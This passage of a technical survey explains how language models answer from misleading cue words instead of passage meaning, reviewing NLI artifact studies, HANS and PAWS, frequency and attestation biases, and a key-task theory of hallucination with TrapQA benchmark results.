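# Surface-word shortcuts in prompted language models, and paraphrasing as a remedy

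## What is a surface-word shortcut?

A surface-word shortcut is a rule that a language model uses to answer a question about a passage from one word or phrase in it rather than from the passage's meaning. The rule often gives the right answer, so it can easily go unnoticed. It fails when the word or phrase suggests a different answer from the one the passage supports. One proposed remedy is to paraphrase the input before the model answers, in the hope of removing the misleading phrase while keeping the meaning.

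Suppose a model is asked whether a film review is positive or negative. The reviewer writes that critics called the film "a complete waste of time", but that they were wrong and she loved it. A model that answers "negative" has relied on the quoted phrase. Such phrases are so common in negative reviews that they usually predict the verdict, but this review is positive.

### Terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text piece by piece. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A *prompted model* is a language model that people use only by giving it input text, called the prompt, without changing its weights. The prompt may contain *demonstrations*, which are example inputs paired with their answers, such as a review followed by the word "positive". A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations, and a zero-shot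 prompt contains none.

In *in-context learning*, a model adapts to a task from the demonstrations in its prompt, and its weights don't change. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, write this as the probability of an answer given the demonstrations and the new input joined end to end. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on a task, which changes its weights. Instruction tuning is a broad form of fine-tuning in which they train the model on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction.

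A *cue* is a word or phrase associated with an answer but not enough to determine it. For example, "a complete waste of time" is a cue for "negative". A *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and an answer that holds in some data even though the cue doesn't make the answer right. A *shortcut* is a rule the model follows that uses the cue instead of the passage's meaning. The film review is a *conflict item* because the cue and the passage point to different answers.

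The word "shortcut" comes from a wider literature on neural networks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. Their best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. They also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to sort by position, so it scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes switched places.

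Both rules fit every training picture, so the network had no way to learn from the pictures which rule the experimenters intended. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives an equivalent example for film reviews. In its toy data, all three positive reviews end in an exclamation mark and none of the three negative reviews do. "Predict positive if the text ends in an exclamation mark" therefore fits the data as well as "predict positive if the writer recommends the film". The two rules give different predictions only on a new review such as "Complete waste of two hours of my time!"

 

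### Negation words and shared words

Most of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, supplied the training examples. To build them, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

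Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which scores about 35%. It was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI. Much of the signal came from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. For example, one worker contradicted a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she is *not* taking money for them. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. Models that received the premise also did far better where the hypothesis revealed the label. One scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. The second figure is still well above chance, so cues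 explain only part of the models' success.

The association between negation and contradiction comes more from the dataset than from English. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), it appears in crowdsourced training data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

Another shortcut relies on words shared by the premise and the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They built a test set, HANS, with many items on which this rule fails. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". Four models with good MultiNLI scores, including BERT, the leading model at the time, predicted entailment almost every time. Their accuracy on the items where the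 rule fails was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same thing happens when a model judges whether two sentences have the same meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, illustrate this with the pair "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT, fine-tuned on a large set of question pairs from the website Quora, scored over 90% on that set but 33% on the paper's new pairs, which share their words but often differ in meaning. Adding about 12,000 such pairs to the training data raised the score on the new pairs to 85%.

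### Why training produces these rules

Training rewards right answers on the training examples, where the rules are nearly always right. In MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 cases that support the shared-word rule and 261 that contradict it. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could keep the shared-word rule and handle these cases with a second crude rule about negation. The negation rule works just as well: *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of 206,175 MultiNLI training examples are entailments containing a negation word. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, add that standard training favours simple features and that models learn them early.

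More data of the same kind does not help. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show why with a small model of a biased writer. Suppose there are two labels, and a word that on its own says nothing about which is right. Whenever the word turns up with one of the labels, the writer discards the example with probability $r$ and draws another. Among the surviving examples that contain the word, the share with the favoured label is

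$$p = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

The share is one half with no bias and two thirds with $r = 0.5$. It does not depend on the number of examples, so a larger dataset only makes the skew easier for a statistician or a model to detect. Gardner and colleagues offer this to approximate the result of human bias, not to describe how people write.

Even a surprisingly small number of counterexamples can help. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, asked why pretrained models such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa do better on HANS than models without pretraining. By their count, 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 training examples are non-entailments in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise. They removed non-entailments from the training data in order of word overlap, highest first, and fine-tuned the models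 again. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and most of the pretrained models were close to chance once the removals reached 6.4% of the training data. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause such a drop.

So pretraining had helped the models generalise from a few examples that break the shortcut, but had not freed them from it. The number of examples needed depends on the pattern. The Quora data contain 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind, yet even the best pretrained model in the comparison reached only 42.6% on PAWS. Tu and colleagues point out that PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. Longer fine-tuning also helped on the challenge sets, where accuracy kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, while accuracy on ordinary items levelled off after about the third.

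### Three sources of a shortcut

The classifiers above learned their rules from a labelled dataset. A prompted model may never have been trained on the task, and its shortcuts can come from other sources.

One source of these shortcuts is the training text. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys work that links such errors to words that appear often, or often appear together, in pretraining data. In one of its examples, the context "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" describes Gates as a visitor, but a model may still answer "founder". The film review is another example if the model leans towards "negative" because its training text contains many bad reviews.

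*Demonstrations* are another source of shortcuts. If every negative review in a few-shot prompt contains "waste of time", the model can learn to treat that phrase as a sign of a negative review. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) tested this by planting trigger words in prompts, and found that models use such shortcuts without any update to their weights. Song and colleagues call shortcuts learned from demonstrations "acquired" and those a model brings to the prompt "instinctive". They suspect that instinctive shortcuts make acquired ones easier to pick up.

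The remaining source is *fine-tuning data*. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning it on up to 512 examples per label. They turned each inference item into a fill-in-the-blank prompt, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" standing for the three labels.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After 512 examples per label |
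|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, ordinary items (accuracy) | 51.1 | 84.3 |
| HANS (accuracy) | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| Quora pairs, ordinary items (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 |
| PAWS (F1) | 51.8 | 29.6 |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at the ordinary task but worse on the items built against the shortcut. On the purest shared-word items in HANS, median accuracy fell below 10% where the right answer was "non-entailment" and reached 100% where it was "entailment". A penalty for moving the weights far from their original values recovered part of the loss, raising the HANS score to 60.2% and lowering the MultiNLI score by 1.6 points. The result shows that fine-tuning on a small task dataset can make a shortcut much stronger. The untuned model got only about half of the ordinary items right, so the result is not evidence that prompted models understand the sentences.

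Instruction tuning may do the same on a larger scale. Sun and colleagues tested pairs of models, one with instruction tuning and one without, on 1,000 HANS items and measured how far accuracy dropped from the entailment items to the non-entailment items. T5-XXL showed no drop, while its instruction-tuned relative, Flan-T5-XXL, dropped 54.8 points. ChatGPT's accuracy dropped 26 points with a zero-shot prompt and 16 points with sixteen demonstrations. Sun and colleagues blame instruction tuning and the training on human feedback that often follows it, but some of their comparisons are weak evidence for that. LLaMA-7B, which has no instruction tuning, had almost no drop, but its accuracy was only 56.65%, and random guessing would also produce no drop. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

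The three sources can produce the same wrong answer to the same review, and telling them apart takes controlled tests.

### Failures that look like shortcuts

A model may get a conflict item wrong because it lacks knowledge the item requires, rather than because of the cue. If the reviewer had written that the critics "were talking through their hats", a model unfamiliar with the idiom could miss the reversal even if "waste of time" had no influence on its answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, found that missing knowledge matters for HANS. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on the HANS non-entailments, but 93.6% on MultiNLI non-entailments with high word overlap. HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the failure, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence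 that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects, yet BERT scored 0% on HANS items that swap the two.

The question may also be *ambiguous*. The review "Critics called it a complete waste of time. I have seen it twice" is not clearly positive or negative, so an answer of "negative" doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem with a pair of questions. One asked why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the other swapped the two centuries. Three of five human raters judged that the questions differ in meaning. The team used only pairs on which at least four raters agreed in their experiments.

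Sensitivity to *prompt layout* is a separate weakness. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied features such as capitals, separators and spacing without changing the wording. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. Song and colleagues count this sensitivity as a kind of shortcut. Unlike in the film-review error, no word in the passage points to the wrong answer, so removing a misleading phrase would not fix it.

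### When a word is legitimate evidence

Readers often rely on individual words, and a model would be no better for ignoring "waste of time" in a review. Researchers disagree about when such reliance counts as a shortcut. Gardner and colleagues take the strict view that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a test of language understanding. For example, "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but it can also be negated or used sarcastically, so a competent reader does not decide from the word alone. They grant that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) compares this view with an older causal one, under which a correlation is spurious when it has no direct causal explanation.

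Joshi and colleagues make the causal view more exact with two probabilities. Let $x$ be the word, $y$ the label, and $Y(\cdot)$ the label that the example would have after a change to the word, with the rest of the text fixed:

$$\mathrm{PN} = p\big(Y(X \neq x) \neq y \mid X = x,\; Y = y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = p\big(Y(X = x) = y \mid X \neq x,\; Y \neq y\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing a word changes the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that putting the word into an example with another label changes that label to $y$. Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as $1 - \mathrm{PS}$, averaged over contexts. A director's name in a review scores low on both measures, and the answer should stay the same whatever the name is. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it together with the words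 around it.

Like "not", the phrase "a complete waste of time" is relevant to a review's verdict but doesn't settle it, because the writer may be quoting someone else. If the review says that critics called the film a complete waste of time and then adds "they were wrong", the reader needs the phrase to know what the critics were wrong about. Had they called the film a masterpiece, "they were wrong" would count against it. A model can legitimately use the phrase as long as its answer also depends on who said it and what the writer says next. It takes the shortcut when it answers "negative" regardless of either.

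## Why can a frequent or strongly associated word outweigh the passage?

A prompted model receives the whole film review, including the sentence in which the reviewer disagrees with the critics. If it still answers "negative", something it had already learned outweighed that sentence. Researchers have looked for the cause in the statistics of the training text, and their explanations fall into two kinds that lead to different predictions. Some are based on how often a word or statement occurs in that text, and others on how strongly it is associated with one answer.

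### Attested statements and common verbs

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies two such influences in natural language inference. In the *attestation bias*, a model is more likely to predict that a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is attested, meaning that the training text probably states it. This can happen even when the premise is unrelated to the hypothesis. In the *relative frequency bias*, a model is more likely to predict entailment when the premise's verb phrase is rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's.

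The team tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on Levy/Holt, a dataset in which premise and hypothesis share two names and differ in the phrase that joins them. Each prompt contained four demonstrations with explanations, because LLaMA and PaLM did little better than chance without them. To decide whether a hypothesis was attested, the team asked the model whether it was true, false or unknown. They then swapped the phrase in each premise for a random one, so that "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas. After the swap, almost every answer of "entails" is a mistake, although a hand check found that about 10% of the new premises happened to entail the hypothesis.

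LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM made this mistake 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as often when they had marked the hypothesis as attested as when they had not. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 41.3% and 18.8%. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true lowered these rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

To test for the frequency bias, McKenna and colleagues used Google's counts of phrases in books to estimate how common each phrase was in the training text. They replaced names with placeholders such as "location X" so the models could not recall facts about them. The three models wrongly affirmed an entailment 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as often when the premise had the rarer phrase.

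This rule often works because specific words entail general ones (anyone who whispers also talks), and general words are more common. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared such pairs of verbs in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found that the general verb was about three times as frequent on average. Frequency is therefore a cue in the same sense as "waste of time".

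The next table shows how much each bias matters on the original items, which McKenna and colleagues split by whether the bias points to the right or wrong answer. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Attestation points the right way | Attestation points the wrong way | Frequency points the right way | Frequency points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
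| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

Attestation does far more damage than frequency. However, the frequency effect may be larger than it looks, because the book counts are only a rough measure of what the models read.

Names seem to trigger recall of the memorised statements. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in each item with other real names of the same type, which leaves the right answer unchanged. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common names. The other two models also did worst with common names. Models were less accurate on a new sentence when their training data contained more about the person or place it named, even though the task required no knowledge of that person or place.

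These models date from 2023 or earlier, but newer models also show the frequency bias. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaMA-3 (8B and 70B), Mistral-7B and a small DeepSeek model, which scored 8 to 14 points lower on items where frequency favored the wrong answer than on items where it favored the right one. The largest model had the largest gap. Fine-tuning on entailment data widened the gaps to between 16 and 25 points, because nearly all the improvement came on items where frequency helped. LLaMA-3-8B rose from 74.0 to 85.2 on those items, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on the others. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reports the attestation bias in two further models and adds that it does harm only when the premise is not itself attested.

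### The latent key-task model

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the competition between cue and passage. In its account, the prompt activates a *key*, a salient feature such as a phrase or a sentence pattern. The key retrieves a *task*, either a relation to look up or a procedure to follow, and the task yields an answer. In the film review, "a complete waste of time" might retrieve the task of reporting the opinion that usually goes with those words, which yields "negative". "They were wrong" might retrieve the task of working out the reviewer's own opinion, which yields "positive".

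A model need not settle on one key. Write $z$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer, $k$ for a key and $t$ for a task. The probability of an answer is a weighted average over all pairs of key and task:

$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_{k,\,t} P(k, t \mid z)\, P(y \mid z; k, t).$$

Here $P(k,t \mid z)$ is the weight the model gives to the pair of key $k$ and task $t$ given the prompt $z$, and $P(y \mid z; k, t)$ is the chance that this pair leads to the answer $y$. Each pair also has a starting weight $\pi(k,t)$, which is the key's frequency in the training text multiplied by the share of the key's occurrences that go with the task.

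Let $k_s$, $t_s$ and $y_s$ be the shortcut's key, task and answer, and $k^*$, $t^*$ and $y^*$ the correct ones. Write $\pi_s$ and $\pi^*$ for the starting weights of the two pairs, and $r_s$ and $r^*$ for the chance that each pair leads to its own answer. Hu and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 is then

$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{r_s\,\pi_s}{r^*\,\pi^*} \;\gtrsim\; 1.$$

The odds of the shortcut answer against the right one are at least roughly the product of two ratios, each comparing the shortcut pair with the correct pair. The first compares their starting weights, and it is at least one because the shortcut is defined as the pair that was more common in training. The second compares how reliably each pair leads to its own answer. Hu and colleagues assume that the shortcut pair is at least as reliable, so this ratio is also at least one and the shortcut answer wins.

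The imbalance can affect either step. In *key-selection bias*, the model relies on the wrong phrase, as when it advises walking to a car wash because the car wash is close by. In *task-retrieval bias*, the phrase is relevant but retrieves the wrong relation. In a hypothetical example from Hu and colleagues, a question describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers, but the words "special relativity" still bring up Einstein.

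### How much can the passage change?

The theorem has no term for the evidence in the passage, but Bayes' rule includes it by multiplying the starting odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "waste of time" key starts at 9 to 1 over the "they were wrong" key, and that each key always leads to its own answer. If the rest of the review favours the correct key by 4 to 1, the shortcut's odds fall to 9 to 4, and the model gives "negative" a probability of 9/13, about 69%. If the review favours the correct key by 20 to 1, the odds fall to 9 to 20 and the probability to about 31%, so the correct answer becomes the more likely one.

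Assumption 3.1 of the theorem sets the evidence to 1 to 1, so once the prompt has activated the two keys, nothing else in it changes their relative weight. A further assumption does the same for the tasks. "Negative" then keeps its full 90%, however clearly the reviewer disagrees with the critics. This comes close to assuming the result, because the more common key has to win if the passage cannot move the odds. It leaves unexplained why the passage moves them so little.

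Hu and colleagues present the assumption as a special case that makes the mathematics tractable, meant for keys that rarely occurred together in training. The assumption fails if a model has learned which phrase to rely on, as it may after training on many reviews in which critics pan a film and the reviewer defends it. Shortcuts should therefore be strongest where the two keys rarely occurred together in training. Hu and colleagues could not test this prediction because the companies do not publish the training text of the models in the study.

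An appendix to the paper has a more useful version. Here the prompt may raise or lower the weight of any pair, but by no more than a factor $B$. At best, the passage divides the shortcut's weight by $B$ and multiplies the correct pair's weight by $B$, which shifts the odds by $B^2$. With $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of shortcut pairs and $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of correct ones,

$$\frac{P(\mathcal{S} \mid z)}{P(\mathcal{F} \mid z)} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{B^2} \cdot \frac{\sum_{\mathcal{S}} \pi(k,t)}{\sum_{\mathcal{F}} \pi(k,t)}.$$

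The shortcut is certain to win if its starting odds exceed $B^2$. With $B = 2$, the passage can shift the odds by at most a factor of 4, so a shortcut that starts at 9 to 1 wins. With $B = 5$, the limit is a factor of 25, and the same shortcut could win or lose. The argument isn't circular, but its conclusion depends on the size of $B$, which Hu and colleagues do not estimate.

The proof of the original theorem is also not fully rigorous, because it drops a factor that compares the share of each key's training uses that the two tasks together cover. Suppose the keys are equally common, the shortcut task goes with its key 50% of the time, and the correct task goes with its key 25% of the time. The theorem gives odds of 2 to 1 for the shortcut. But if the two tasks together cover 90% of the uses of the shortcut key and only 30% of the uses of the correct key, the full calculation gives odds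 of 2 to 3, which favor the correct task. The theorem is reliable only where the difference in starting weights is large or the dropped factor is close to one.

In a follow-up with some of the same authors, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, let the question's own words count. With $x$ for the question, and the ratio turned round to match the one above, their formula is

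$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z, x)}{P(y^* \mid z, x)} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(k_s)}{\pi(k^*)} \cdot \frac{P(x \mid k_s)}{P(x \mid k^*)}.$$

The added ratio compares how strongly the question is associated with each key in the training text. A rare key can now outweigh a common one if the question's words are closely associated with it. Tong and colleagues still assume that the text around the question favours neither key, and that the model's associations match the counts in its training text.

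### Scientists with similar careers

To test their account, Hu and colleagues built TrapQA, a set of questions in which a familiar association suggests one answer but a decisive detail requires another. Most of the questions are about scientists. For these, they collected 9,090 profiles from Wikipedia, removed the names and kept the most similar pairs. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fits both people and a fact that rules one of them out. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the correct answer is Witten.

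Each model chose between the two scientists given only their names and, as a control, given their full profiles. In separate conversations, it also answered two yes-or-no probes, in this case whether Einstein had won the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten had. The probes are meant to separate models that lack a fact from models that have it but don't use it. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 without web search, each with less and more reasoning before the answer. All four companies have since released newer models.

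All figures in the table are percentages. The last three columns refer to the names-only questions.

| Model and reasoning level | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Errors when both probes were right | Errors when a probe was wrong | Share of errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90 | 0.17 | 18.99 | 39.74 | 60.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22 | 0 | 2.62 | 28.86 | 36.26 |
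| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23 | 3.38 | 34.46 | 41.30 | 55.10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56 | 0 | 6.04 | 27.89 | 45.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.50 | 0 | 2.01 | 19.05 | 78.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.15 | 0 | 2.59 | 27.27 | 80.43 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76 | 0 | 7.91 | 34.52 | 57.56 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26 | 0 | 6.25 | 37.20 | 53.00 |

More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 slightly, and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates should be treated with caution because it wrote the questions. Results were similar on extra questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, where GPT-5.2 missed 7.2%, 9.6% and 17.4% respectively.

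Supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors. The models could therefore apply the sentence about the Nobel Prize, which was in the prompt with or without the profiles. They made errors when they had to recall the facts about each candidate. So the scientist questions are better evidence that an association can outweigh what a model knows than that it can outweigh a passage.

By Hu and colleagues' measure, missing knowledge explains few of the errors. The model got both probes wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors in any setting, and in most settings it got both right in over half of its errors. However, the measure can overstate what a model knows. The right answers to the two probes are always opposite, so a model that says "yes" to everything gets one right, and a model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat made almost as many errors with both probes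 right (34%) as without (41%), which could mean that it failed to use its knowledge or that many of its right probes were guesses. Tong and colleagues used a separate knowledge test and repeated answers to sort errors on the scientist questions, and attributed 43% to missing knowledge and 35% to distraction by a competing association.

The probes also hint that missing the fact that rules out the wrong candidate leads to more errors than missing the fact about the right one. When GPT-5.2 at high reasoning got only one probe right, its error rate was 46% if it had missed the fact about the wrong candidate and 32% if it had missed the one about the right candidate. All eight settings showed the same order, though the Gemini figures rest on a few dozen questions. A model that does not recall that Einstein won the prize has no basis for ruling him out, and he fits the rest of the description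 well.

The models got ten questions wrong in all eight settings, far more than would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that different models share shortcuts, but some questions may be harder than others. The models also often reported high confidence in their wrong answers. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat's reported confidence averaged 85 out of 100 whether it was right or wrong.

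### Everyday instructions

The other part of TrapQA is more like the film review, because the prompt contains the decisive detail. This part has 500 questions, each with two possible actions. Hu and colleagues started with pairs of words that people readily associate and had GPT write scenarios in which the obvious choice fails. In one scenario, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. One of the models chose to walk.

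| Model | Errors out of 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 182 | 36.4% |

There were 211 questions that at least one model missed. The share of such questions was highest, at 59%, for tests that need the machine to be present and working, and was 12% for tasks that involve a label fixed to an object. Hu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, because the groups vary in size and weren't designed for comparison.

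These errors show that models can miss a constraint in the prompt. They are weaker evidence that an association caused the miss. A model that chooses to walk may not have realized that a brake test needs the trailer, and the questions have no matched versions without the tempting association. Some answers are also debatable. One question is about how to tell a projection operator about a spare cable during a live show, and the official answer is to message the operator over the show chat instead of walking up. Claude checked the questions for ambiguity and the team removed weak ones by hand, but the team reports no human score.

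### Fame does not explain the errors

Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by the length of their Wikipedia page, its number of external links and its page views from 2020 to 2025. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions. In all eight settings, the models made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if raw frequency decided which key wins.

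| Model and reasoning level | Errors when the wrong candidate was more famous | Errors when the wrong candidate was not more famous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 34.7% | 41.3% |

The questions were easier still when at least one of the two candidates was in the top 1% for fame. At high reasoning, GPT-5.2's error rate was 5.1% on these questions and 10.9% on the others.

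This fits poorly with the simplest reading of Theorem 3.4, in which the two names are the keys and the more common name starts with an advantage. One possible defence is that fame has two opposing effects. A model may be more likely to choose a famous name, but it has also learned more about that person, including the fact that rules them out. For example, almost any model has learned that Einstein won a Nobel Prize. This extra knowledge could hide a real bias towards famous names.

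A further result makes that defence less convincing. When a model gets only one probe right, its answers to the probes don't settle the choice between the candidates, so any preference for the more famous scientist should be visible. Here the models chose the more famous scientist between 45% and 50% of the time. Claude at low reasoning and DeepSeek V3.2 Chat slightly but significantly favoured the less famous one. Wikipedia traffic is only a proxy for how often a name appears in the training text, but a strong preference for common names should still have been detectable.

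The result seems to conflict with McKenna and colleagues' finding that common names made inference worse, but the tasks differ. The scientist questions require knowledge about the people in them, while Levy/Holt items can be solved without it, so stored facts can only get in the way there. Familiarity may well bring more knowledge in both cases but help only when the question requires it.

### A link to one answer

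Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a specific link between a person and an award, institution, role or field. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with a question that asks which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but wasn't associated with the act All-Stars. Both men recorded for the label, and the All-Stars clause rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him. If the training text links the label more closely with Clapton, mentioning it still favours him.

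Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give a way to measure such links. (They are a different team from the one that tested Flan-T5 on HANS.) They look at *subsequences*, words that appear in a given order but not necessarily side by side. The association between a subsequence $s$ in the prompt and an output $o$ is

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)},$$

where $P(o)$ is how often the output appears across all prompts and $P(o \mid s)$ is how often it appears when the prompt contains $s$. Dividing by $P(o)$ separates association from raw frequency. Suppose a model names some singer in 20% of its answers, with or without a certain phrase in the prompt. The singer is a frequent answer, but the association is $\log 1 = 0$. A singer whom it names in 1% of answers overall and in 20% of those with the phrase has an association of $\log 20$, about 3.

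In their leading example, Olmo-7B, a small open model, has to name a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would be correct. The model tends to name singers born elsewhere, and it becomes more likely to say Elton John if the prompt adds that the singer never watched *The Lion King*. The added sentence gives no reason to choose Elton John, but it mentions a film he wrote songs for. Similarly, "they were wrong" leaves the words "waste of time" in the review.

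Sun and colleagues then add up the associations of all the subsequences in a prompt $s'$:

$$\log P(o \mid s') = \sum_{s \text{ in } s'} \Psi(o, s) + \log P(o).$$

A wrong answer wins if its total is higher than the right answer's. Tong and colleagues' formula includes both the starting weights and the prompt's contribution, but for simplicity they assume that the two answers are equally common to begin with, which cancels the last term. The key-task theorem instead keeps the starting weights and leaves out the prompt's contribution. Given the fame result, the prompt's associations seem to matter more than the starting weights for the scientist questions.

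The sum is valid only if the subsequences act independently, and in language they plainly don't. "Waste", "waste of time" and "complete waste of time" overlap, so adding their associations counts much of the same evidence several times. The effect of "wrong" also depends on what the critics said, so it has no fixed association with "positive". The account can treat "waste of time ... wrong" as a subsequence with its own association, but a model would have to learn that longer pattern separately.

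The link between a long combination of words and the word that follows is hard to learn. Under simplified assumptions, Sun and colleagues derive a limit on how strongly training corrects the link between a subsequence and the next word. The limit is proportional to how often the subsequence occurs, multiplied by the gap between the model's prediction and the training data. A short, common phrase therefore gets frequent correction, while a long combination such as "critics called it a waste of time, but they were wrong" gets very little, even if the model predicts it badly. This could explain why the passage moves the odds so little, which the key-task theorem had to assume. Frequency also has a different role here, because frequent patterns are learned better, whichever answer they favour.

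Olmo-7B's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could compare the model's errors with it. For each wrong output, they found the subsequence of the prompt that most reliably triggered it. They then measured what share of the training documents containing the trigger also contained the wrong output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error when they changed the rest of the prompt. The correlation is strong, but it covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and cannot establish that the documents caused the errors.

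To test whether repetition strengthens a shortcut, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people with facts in common and continued the training of three small models on texts about them. They varied how often one shared fact appeared with one member of each pair, and reversed the arrangement for the other. As the imbalance grew from none to its maximum, the models' preference for the matching person rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3. Repetition did strengthen the shortcut, but the repeated item was a pairing of a person with a fact. A paraphrasing method that only picks the more frequent wording could leave such a pairing intact.

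However, a strong link between a keyword and a candidate answer is not enough to cause an error. Tong and colleagues replaced single keywords in the scientist questions with an average of the model's word representations. This shifted the balance between the two candidates about as much in 612 correct answers (0.50) as in 454 wrong ones (0.45). But pairs of keywords pushed towards opposite candidates more often in wrong answers (19.3% of pairs) than in correct ones (13.7%).

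## How do the examples and answer labels in a prompt create shortcuts?

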